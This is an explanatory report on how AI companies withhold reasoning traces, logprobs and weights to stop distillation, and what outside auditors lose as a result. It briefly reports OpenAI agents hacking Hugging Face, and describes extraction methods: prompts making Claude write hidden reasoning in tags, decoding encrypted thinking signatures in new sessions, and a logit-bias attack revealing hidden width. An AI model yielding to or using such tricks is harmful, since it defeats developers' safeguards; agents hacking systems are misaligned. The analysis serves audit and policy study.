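# Anti-distillation secrecy and outside auditors' access to AI models

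## Distillation, audits and the parts of a model that can be withheld

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models that keep much of the ability of large ones. A rival can also do this without permission, by sending thousands of questions to a competitor's model and training on the replies. Partly to prevent this, the companies that build the most capable models withhold much of what those models produce and contain. Outside auditors, meaning people or organizations outside a company that assess its models or safety practices, say they need some of this material to judge whether a model is safe.

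The two claims conflicted in August 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had let three outside researchers investigate how its AI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their private report to OpenAI contained over a hundred raw snippets of the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI limited the public version to thirty for intellectual property reasons. Intellectual property covers more than distillation, but raw reasoning is also a prime target for unauthorised copiers, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

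### How distillation works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a chosen quantity called the loss. In distillation, the loss measures how badly the student model predicts text that the teacher model produced or might have produced.

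The developer sends a collection of prompts to the teacher, stores the replies and usually throws out the bad ones. The developer then fine-tunes an existing model, the student, by continuing its training on the stored pairs of prompt and reply. None of this requires a large laboratory. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, fine-tuned students of seven and eight billion weights on the replies to 10,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic, making three passes over the data on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

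Suppose the developer of the student can see only text. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the teacher's reply and $p_S$ for the student's probabilities. The loss on that reply is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_S(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token that the teacher in fact produced. Zhang and colleagues use this loss, with a reply that consists of a reasoning trace followed by the answer.

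If the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ over the whole vocabulary $V$, the student can learn from every token the teacher might have written:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The second formula reduces to the first if the token the teacher sampled is given probability 1 and all the others 0. Averaged over infinitely many replies, the two losses are equal, because each token appears in the replies with probability $p_T$. Seeing the probabilities therefore helps by getting more information from each reply, so distillation needs fewer replies.

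*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemini models. The model must label a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as Neutral, Positive or Negative. Google's interface returned log-probabilities (logprobs), the natural logarithms of the probabilities, and the exponential function turns these back into percentages. The last two columns show two imaginary students, added here for comparison.

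| Next token | Teacher's logprob | Teacher's probability | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% | 60% | 60% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% | 30% | 10% |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% | 10% | 30% |

The teacher's answer is "Neutral". On that text alone, both students have the same loss, −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51, although A ranks the other two labels as the teacher does and B reverses them. Training on the teacher's three probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, gives A a lower loss (0.523) than B (0.528). The gap is small because this teacher is nearly certain. If the teacher split its probability 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the losses would be 0.97 for A and 1.30 for B.

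A developer without logprobs could estimate the same numbers by asking the question repeatedly. "Positive" would come up about once in 124 replies and "Negative" about once in 278. Estimating the probability of "Negative" to within roughly a tenth of its value would require seeing it about a hundred times, which would take some 28,000 queries. One reply with logprobs gives all three figures. However, interfaces return only the most likely alternatives (up to 20 per token in Gemini's case), and matching probabilities is awkward if the two models divide text into different tokens.

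Reasoning traces also help by giving the student many more things to predict. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. One exercise in the paper by Zhang and colleagues is to find the number k that makes one combination of two vectors parallel to another. The answer is −1/3. A student trained on only the answer has a few tokens to imitate, and it can lower its loss by memorising them. A student trained on a trace must also predict the statement that parallel vectors have proportional components, the equations that follow from it, and the check at the end. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, wrote traces that averaged about 6,130 tokens on such problems.

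Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which student models learned to reason much better from traces than from final answers. In their own experiment, fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's answers alone lowered its score on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent. They suspect that the original model was already unusually well fitted to that test, in which case the drop would overstate the harm.

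Whether distillation is legitimate depends on permission, since the technique is the same either way. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when a company does it in-house or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation is done without the permission of the teacher model's owner, usually against its terms of use. Authorised distillers can often train on the teacher's full probabilities or inner states, while adversarial distillers generally have only what the public interface returns, which gives companies a reason to care what it returns.

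### What a company can show or withhold

A company can withhold everything about a model from paying customers except its answers. These include the final text and, for agents, the commands the model issues to other software. Some distillation requires only answers, so keeping the rest secret can make copying harder or more expensive but cannot rule it out.

A reasoning summary is a shortened paraphrase that users see instead of the trace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a separate model to write the summary, according to the *Thinking* page of its developer documentation. Zhang and colleagues put the median summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 592 tokens, with the hidden trace typically about four times as long.

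The raw trace is the unedited text of the model's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI bill customers for every token of it but don't let them read it, and Google does the same, according to its *Gemini thinking*. All three can also give customers the reasoning in an encrypted form that only the company can read. A developer's program can send this back with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off.

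Logprobs show how close the model came to writing something else, which neither the answer nor the trace reveals. For example, a classification the model gave a 51% probability reads the same as one it gave 99%.

Activations are the intermediate values a model computes as it processes an input. Each of the model's many layers produces thousands of them per token. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, try to determine from these values what information the model is using, which may differ from what it writes.

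Weights are the most valuable item on the list. Anyone with a copy has no need to distil the model. They can run it without the company's knowledge, compute any activation or logprob, and fine-tune away its safeguards. They can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Gradients make it far easier to search for inputs that cause failures.

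Architecture is the design the weights fit into: the number and size of the layers and how they connect. Training details cover the data, code, settings, amount of computing and methods used at each stage. Disclosing the architecture and training details would help a competitor build a comparable model from scratch, but would not give them the finished model. This risk is different from distillation, although companies tend to treat both as intellectual property issues.

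### Four kinds of access

Auditors sort these items by the access each requires. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual scheme, which borrows three terms from software testing and adds a fourth. The techniques in the last column also come from that paper.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
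| Black-box | Can send inputs and see final outputs | Standard test sets; hand-written attacks; automated search for bad outputs by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Also sees some intermediate information, such as logprobs or raw traces | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Can inspect or alter activations, gradients and weights | Gradient-based attacks; interpretability; fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |
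| Outside-the-box | Has documents, code, training data, internal test results and staff to question | Review of methods and data; tests aimed at known weak points |

The first three kinds of access are cumulative, each including what the one before it allows. Outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could have the complete weights and still not know what data the model was trained on or which of the company's internal tests it failed.

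The line between grey-box and white-box access is blurry. Casper and colleagues allow that grey-box access may include some activations, but they list interpretability work as possible only with white-box access. It is simplest to treat activations as white-box throughout. Their scheme, which predates the first commercial reasoning models by a few months, does not include raw reasoning traces. These belong with the grey-box items because they are intermediate products that an auditor can read without access to the model's internals.

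They also describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any process on the model, including computing gradients and fine-tuning, but only indirectly, and cannot copy the weights. This arrangement permits every technique in the white-box row of the table. It matters for the dispute with the companies because it lets an auditor learn about a model without giving the auditor, or a thief who breaks into the auditor's computers, a copy to take away.

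### Who the auditors are

Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the company, though not always for a fee. One such evaluator is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and whether they misbehave. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, while Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another safety research group. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000. Such agreements are mostly one-off, and the public rarely sees their terms. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the developer can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

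Government institutes do similar work. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They can draw on classified knowledge, for instance about weapons, that private evaluators lack. According to Casper and colleagues, a 2023 American executive order told NIST to write guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities and the Department of Energy to build tools for assessing threats to security and critical infrastructure. The order has since been revoked.

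Some independent researchers, at universities or on their own, open an ordinary account and test what any customer can test. Brundage and colleagues would not call this auditing, a word they reserve for rigorous verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. But they say most outside assessment today relies on public information and publicly available products. Because these researchers have access only to the public interface, they lose information each time a company cuts what the interface returns.

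### How the public interfaces narrowed

OpenAI started the practice of hiding reasoning in September 2024 with o1-preview, its first model to write a long trace before answering. Users could not see the raw trace, and the model did not supply logprobs either. GPT-4o, an older model that answers directly, had supplied them, but no OpenAI reasoning model has done so since o1-preview, according to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*.

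Anthropic followed in May 2025 with the Claude 4 models, which returned a summary of their thinking, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explained to developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had returned its thinking in full.

For a time, Google moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 it introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and Dong wrote in the announcement, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Customers who had been getting logprobs from preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 then complained in a forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that their requests had started failing. J_Kvt, who could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, later asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, and was told that logprobs "are no longer returned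 for 3.X models" and that this was intended. Nobody gave a reason, so attributing the change to distillation would be a guess.

By late 2026 the three companies had nearly the same policy on revealing their models' reasoning. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra that it does not expose raw reasoning and that they must request a summary if they want one. Developers may have to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest reasoning models. The interface also discards stored reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or another family of models, which OpenAI describes as one of its safeguards against distillation.

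In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the message with which OpenAI's software rejected requests for logprobs on GPT-5 models, which said that reasoning models do not support them. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models did return logprobs once the developer switched reasoning off. Developers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra, so unless OpenAI now allows logprobs with reasoning on, its strongest public model does not provide them.

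Anthropic also offers no setting that returns the raw trace of any Claude model. On Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent models, developers get a summary of the reasoning only if they ask for it, and a request that tries to draw the reasoning out in the answer itself may be refused. Anthropic's interface never offered logprobs in the years when OpenAI's and Google's did. The company has since tightened the rules on how developers may reuse encrypted reasoning, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that the purpose is to protect against distillation. The new rules apply to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models they apply only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

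Google offers summaries of the reasoning for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, according to its page *Thinking*, which lists models up to Gemini 4 Argon. On that page, Google first says that users of Agent Studio, its tool for trying out models, can see the "full thinking process", but further down it describes the same panel as showing summarised steps. Developers using the programming interface get only the final output by default. To read the raw reasoning of a current model from any of the three companies, a researcher now needs that company's agreement.

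## The companies' case for withholding reasoning traces, probabilities and weights

The companies argue that rivals are copying their models on a large scale, that copying costs far less than the original work, that copies may lack the original's safeguards, and that the hidden material would make copying easier. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, argues first that distillation is a safety issue and then that exact reasoning traces need protection for cyber safety. The evidence that copying happens is strong, but the evidence on the other three points is thinner, and much of it comes from the companies.

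### The copying campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributes roughly four-fifths of them to MiniMax, a fifth to Moonshot and about one per cent to DeepSeek.

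Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Individual prompts looked harmless. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. The copying was revealed when variations on that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

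DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a substitute for the hidden trace. It also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reinforcing its successful attempts at problems. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis and tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. MiniMax wanted coding and tool use by agents. In that kind of work, much of what is worth copying is in the code and commands, which Claude has to show anyway.

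Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked MiniMax's timing against its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

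Google also publicly reported a smaller case that February. A single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, but didn't name any of them.

By September the volumes were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies. Alibaba, by far the largest user, attached the same prompt to every request, instructing Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering, and Claude did so. At its peak the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

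Moonshot and DeepSeek got round the encryption by saving the "thinking signatures" that Claude's interface returns in place of raw traces, opening new sessions and getting Claude to turn the signatures back into readable text. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi models. Another company, which Anthropic does not name, tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for drawing out the reasoning, and then used the tricks that had worked in a larger campaign.

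OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that used much the same method. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out as plain text. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw a little of this on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, the number of users had reached 15,000.

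OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it would share nothing further "for security reasons". Outside researchers had reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which supports its account of the method but not its claim about who was responsible.

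| Accuser and date | Accused | Period | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Google, February 2026 | Nobody named | Not stated | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
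| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot, for part of it | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 prompts |

Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. It gives no volumes for SenseTime or for MiniMax's more recent activity.

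The fullest reply from the accused side came in July, after American officials said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days, so Fable can hardly have been the basis of K3. But Xian's reply doesn't address the 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic had reported in February.

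On September 8, three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how those companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. The second claim is true of the technique, but it does not rebut the charge about false accounts.

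Somebody is almost certainly harvesting these models' outputs in bulk. Who is responsible is less certain, though Anthropic's attributions are more detailed than OpenAI's. The totals need careful reading because they count requests rather than examples that ended up in a training set. For example, most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up material already harvested. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, helping to build its training infrastructure.

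### What copying costs, and what it gains

Anthropic says that distillation lets a rival acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, for example, these would have cost the distillers $1.5 million to $4 million. CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

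CNAS compares this haul with the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. It says that even divided among the three companies, the haul would be larger by orders of magnitude. That overstates it. An equal division would give each company about 8 to 21 times R1's data, and the real division was very unequal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to some 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. On the February figures, MiniMax could have built a large part of its fine-tuning data from Claude, but DeepSeek could not. (The September figures are another matter, since DeepSeek's volume in two weeks of July was 80 times its earlier total.)

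Cheap data alone does not make a model cheap to build, because a distiller still needs a capable model to start from and enough computing power to train it further. Nobody outside the distilling companies knows how much the copied data improved their models. CNAS explains that finding out would mean training the same model twice, with and without the data, and that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which fits with distillation but also with Chinese companies choosing to spend their limited resources on skills that sell.

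CNAS argues instead from the companies' behaviour, saying that if distillation were not worthwhile, firms in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error". This is a reasonable argument that the gain exceeds the cost, but the cost is low, so the gain need not be very large. The argument doesn't establish Anthropic's stronger claim that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

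### Whether copies lose the safeguards

The safety argument is that a distilled model can lack the original's safeguards. A company trains its model to refuse certain requests, runs separate programs called classifiers to check prompts and replies, and has staff who look for suspicious accounts and ban them. A distiller collects only the replies, so the student model trained on them comes without the classifiers and account checks. It learns to refuse only if the collected replies include refusals, which a distiller has good reason to discard.

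In February the Frontier Model Forum wrote that malicious actors could copy a model's abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures, and Anthropic wrote that copies were "unlikely" to retain them. By September Anthropic was stating without qualification that its safeguards do not transfer. It added that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, a company cannot solve the problem by blocking dangerous topics, because general reasoning ability carries over to them. Anthropic's report doesn't describe the experiment, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

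The main weakness of this argument is that neither Anthropic nor the Forum compares the distilled copy with what the same company would have released otherwise, which is the comparison needed to know how much danger distillation adds. A company that copies Claude without its safeguards can train the copy to refuse things too, and a company that never distilled anything might still release a model with poor safeguards. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can erode safety training, but says only that the original guardrails "do not necessarily transfer". If the company then publishes the copy's weights, users can remove the remaining safeguards by fine-tuning, but that is true of any open model.

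A weaker version of the argument still holds. Distillation probably makes some developers' models more capable, and if those developers take fewer precautions, that adds risk. Zhipu is the most worrying example. Anthropic says that Zhipu, before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, ran a distillation campaign aimed at the hacking abilities of leading American models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public. Nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from the campaign.

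In the same episode, Zhipu began with Fable and gave up, according to Anthropic, because Fable's safeguards against hacking requests spoiled the results. It then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, where its employees thought the safeguards were weaker. So in the case with the clearest safety stakes, Anthropic credits limits on what the model would help with for stopping the copying of Fable. Hiding the reasoning may have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

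### The national-security argument

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep a lead in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that found the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. Distillation helps Chinese companies make up part of this disadvantage. When a Chinese company trains on Claude's replies, American chips have already generated them, and CNAS notes that this frees the company's own chips for other uses. Once one Chinese company has improved its models this way, others can distil from those models.

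Anthropic further concludes that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as evidence that chip controls don't work, when some of that progress came from American models. It adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying as well as original training. The argument is coherent, but its strength depends on how much of the progress came from distillation, which nobody can measure.

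The other worry is military use. Just Security cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of contracts in which the Chinese armed forces bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS mentions that a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on one such system. This is good evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese AI, but it would presumably still do so if distillation stopped, with somewhat worse models. As before, the size of that difference matters, but nobody knows it.

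If the national-security argument is entirely correct, it is a strong reason to keep Chinese companies from collecting millions of raw traces, but a weaker reason to withhold a few hundred from an American or British auditor. How much weaker depends on what kind of secret the traces contain.

### Three kinds of secret

The material that companies withhold could help a rival in three different ways. A rival could use a model's outputs as training data. It could learn facts about the model itself, such as its architecture or, at the extreme, its weights. It could also learn which training methods work, how to choose data, how to build good practice tasks, and which promising ideas failed.

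Training data, know-how and weights leak in different ways. Training data is useful in bulk, so a company can let someone read a hundred traces without losing much. Know-how can leak in a paragraph, or in a single number such as the width of a model's layers, and the company can't make it secret again. Weights fill a very large file, and few people on either side would object to guarding it closely. CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in doing so, and describes distillation as a way around those defences because it doesn't require access to the weights.

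The claim that access to hidden traces makes copying easier is of the first kind. Distillers evidently believe it, since they have gone to so much trouble to extract traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, some on exact traces and others on high-level summaries. The students trained on exact traces did better, even after both groups received a small amount of reinforcement learning. This supports withholding traces in an area where a copy could do real harm.

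Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, find that data anyone can easily get from current interfaces can improve a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces, if the student then goes through reinforcement learning. This may be compatible with OpenAI's result. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and compared exact traces with summaries, whereas Javaheri and colleagues warn about any information from which an attacker can reconstruct an approximate trace. But if they are right about how a serious rival would train, withholding the exact text protects the companies less than OpenAI's experiment suggests.

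Companies can share reasoning traces with auditors relatively easily because distillation requires many of them. Even the small experiment by Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 replies. An auditor who reads or even publishes a few hundred traces gives a distiller very little. However, distillers pose as researchers, so companies have reason to verify who the auditors are and to limit how much they can extract. Anthropic reported in February that fraudsters most often set up accounts through educational access, programmes for security researchers and start-up schemes, and that it had tightened its checks on all three.

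### How probabilities can reveal architecture

Logprobs help with distillation, but they first caused trouble because until 2024 people could use them to work out part of a model's architecture.

At its last step, a language model has boiled down everything it has read into a list of $d$ numbers called the hidden vector, $h$. The number $d$ is the model's hidden width, one of the basic facts about its design. The model then multiplies $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$, with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, to get a score for every token:

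$$z = Wh$$

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while $d$ is typically a few thousand. So although each list of scores is 100,000 numbers long, it is always a mixture of the same few thousand columns of $W$. Put the scores from $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the hidden vectors side by side in a matrix $H$. Then

$$Z = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z) \le d$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns of which none is a linear combination of the others. Here the rank cannot exceed the hidden width, $d$, however many prompts someone collects. The collector can therefore find $d$ by adding prompts until the rank stops rising.

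An interface that offers logprobs does not return the scores themselves. The logprob of token $i$ is

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}$$

The term after the minus sign is the same for every token in the list, so subtracting one token's logprob from all the others cancels it. This leaves the differences between scores, which are enough.

In a toy model with four tokens, A to D, and a hidden width of two, the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

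| Prompt | Hidden vector (invisible to the user) | Scores of A, B, C, D | B, C and D minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 1, 2, −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 | −2, 1, 2 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 | 0, 5, 0 |

The user can compute the last column from logprobs. Its third row is twice the first row plus the second: 2 × (1, 2, −1) + (−2, 1, 2) = (0, 5, 0). Any other third prompt would also produce a combination of the first two rows, with different multipliers. The three rows therefore have rank two, not the maximum of three, so the hidden width is two. For a real model of width 4,096, the user would need more than 4,096 prompts and the scores of more than 4,096 tokens for each. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact combination of others, so in practice the user looks for the point after which additional directions in the data shrink to almost nothing.

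Interfaces returned only the few most likely tokens, but OpenAI also let developers encourage or ban particular words by adding a fixed amount, called a logit bias, to the score of any token they chose. A user could add a large bias to a few tokens at a time to push them to the top of the list, read their logprobs and subtract the bias again. Repeating this through the vocabulary gave the full list of scores.

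Two groups published the attack in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the main models behind ChatGPT at the time, but left it out of the paper at OpenAI's request. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that width at about 4,096, for under $1,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the logprobs that users saw, which made it much harder to collect full lists of scores.

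A rival learned only a little from this attack. A standard model with $L$ layers of width $d$ has roughly $12Ld^2$ weights in those layers, so a width of 4,096 and a typical 32 layers would imply a model of about 6.4 billion weights. This estimate fails for the many large models that are now divided into "experts", only a few of which work on each token. The attack also revealed nothing about the weights in the earlier layers, where almost all of the model's ability lies.

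The fix also left ordinary logprobs in place. OpenAI's older models kept returning the top 20, so the 2024 attack alone cannot justify the later decision to return none with reasoning models. The justification has to be preventing distillation. Logprobs help distillers but are not essential to them. Anthropic has never offered logprobs, and distillers have still sent Claude well over a hundred million requests.

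Finlayson and colleagues saw an advantage in the leak. All of a model's score lists lie in the space spanned by the columns of its own $W$, so that space works as a fingerprint. If a company quietly replaces the model, customers can tell because the new scores will fall outside the old space. An auditor could use this to check that the model on sale is still the one it tested. Closing the leak protected a minor secret but removed this check.

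### Know-how and the commercial motive

Critics suspect that the companies' real concern is competition, and the companies have been fairly open about it. OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), listed both competitive advantage and monitoring among the reasons for hiding the traces. OpenAI wanted to read the model's unpolished thoughts for signs of trouble, which meant not training them to be presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished version. The monitoring argument is a reason to withhold raw traces from the public, but if anything it supports showing them to auditors.

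According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI has also complained to American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies. CNAS, which is sympathetic to the companies, says that their strategies depend on having more capable products than their competitors, and that the harm from helping a competitor outweighs the fees it pays. Just Security argues that the companies spend billions on training and can earn it back only if their models' abilities remain more or less exclusive.

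Others object that the companies have no right to complain about distillation. Just Security acknowledges that the companies trained their own models on data scraped from the internet, and experts whom Shen quotes argue that copying a model's outputs is not intellectual property theft, because nobody holds copyright in them. Even if these objections show that distillation is fair, it can still be dangerous, because a copied model can help a hacker.

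The commercial motive matters more in deciding how far to trust the companies' judgement about what to withhold. A company that worried only about safety would weigh the risk of copying against the benefits of openness, including those to its own customers. O'Shei points out that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A company that also gains commercially from secrecy will tend to withhold more than safety requires. It will probably do so in good faith, since safety and commercial interest usually lead to the same decision. They lead to different decisions when the material would be of little use as training data but might teach a competitor something.

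A company's know-how can be hidden in the same documents and traces that an auditor wants to see, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether a given passage contains any. Some of it also leaks through ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum describes how an attacker can ask a model to grade answers and explain its criteria in full, which reveals how the model judges quality. Protecting know-how also has a safety rationale if faster progress by less careful rivals is dangerous. That rationale is separate from the argument about stripped safeguards, and the evidence from the distillation campaigns does little to support it.

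OpenAI kept at least seventy snippets of reasoning out of the public report on the Hugging Face investigation, citing intellectual property. So few snippets would have been almost useless for distillation, which requires thousands. OpenAI's explanation makes more sense if it was worried about what a competitor might learn from reading them.

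## The auditors' case for seeing more than answers

Auditors argue that a company that shows only its model's answers also limits, perhaps unintentionally, which of the model's faults outsiders can find. Casper and colleagues made the founding case for this view in 2024, when nearly all outside testing of proprietary models consisted of sending prompts and reading replies. They argue that such testing can reveal failures but can seldom rule them out. A more recent review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), accepts the point but adds that deeper access may raise security concerns for developers.

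### Why a clean result proves little

Suppose a model does something dangerous on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts it might receive, and an auditor tries $m$ prompts at random. The chance that the auditor never sees the behaviour is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

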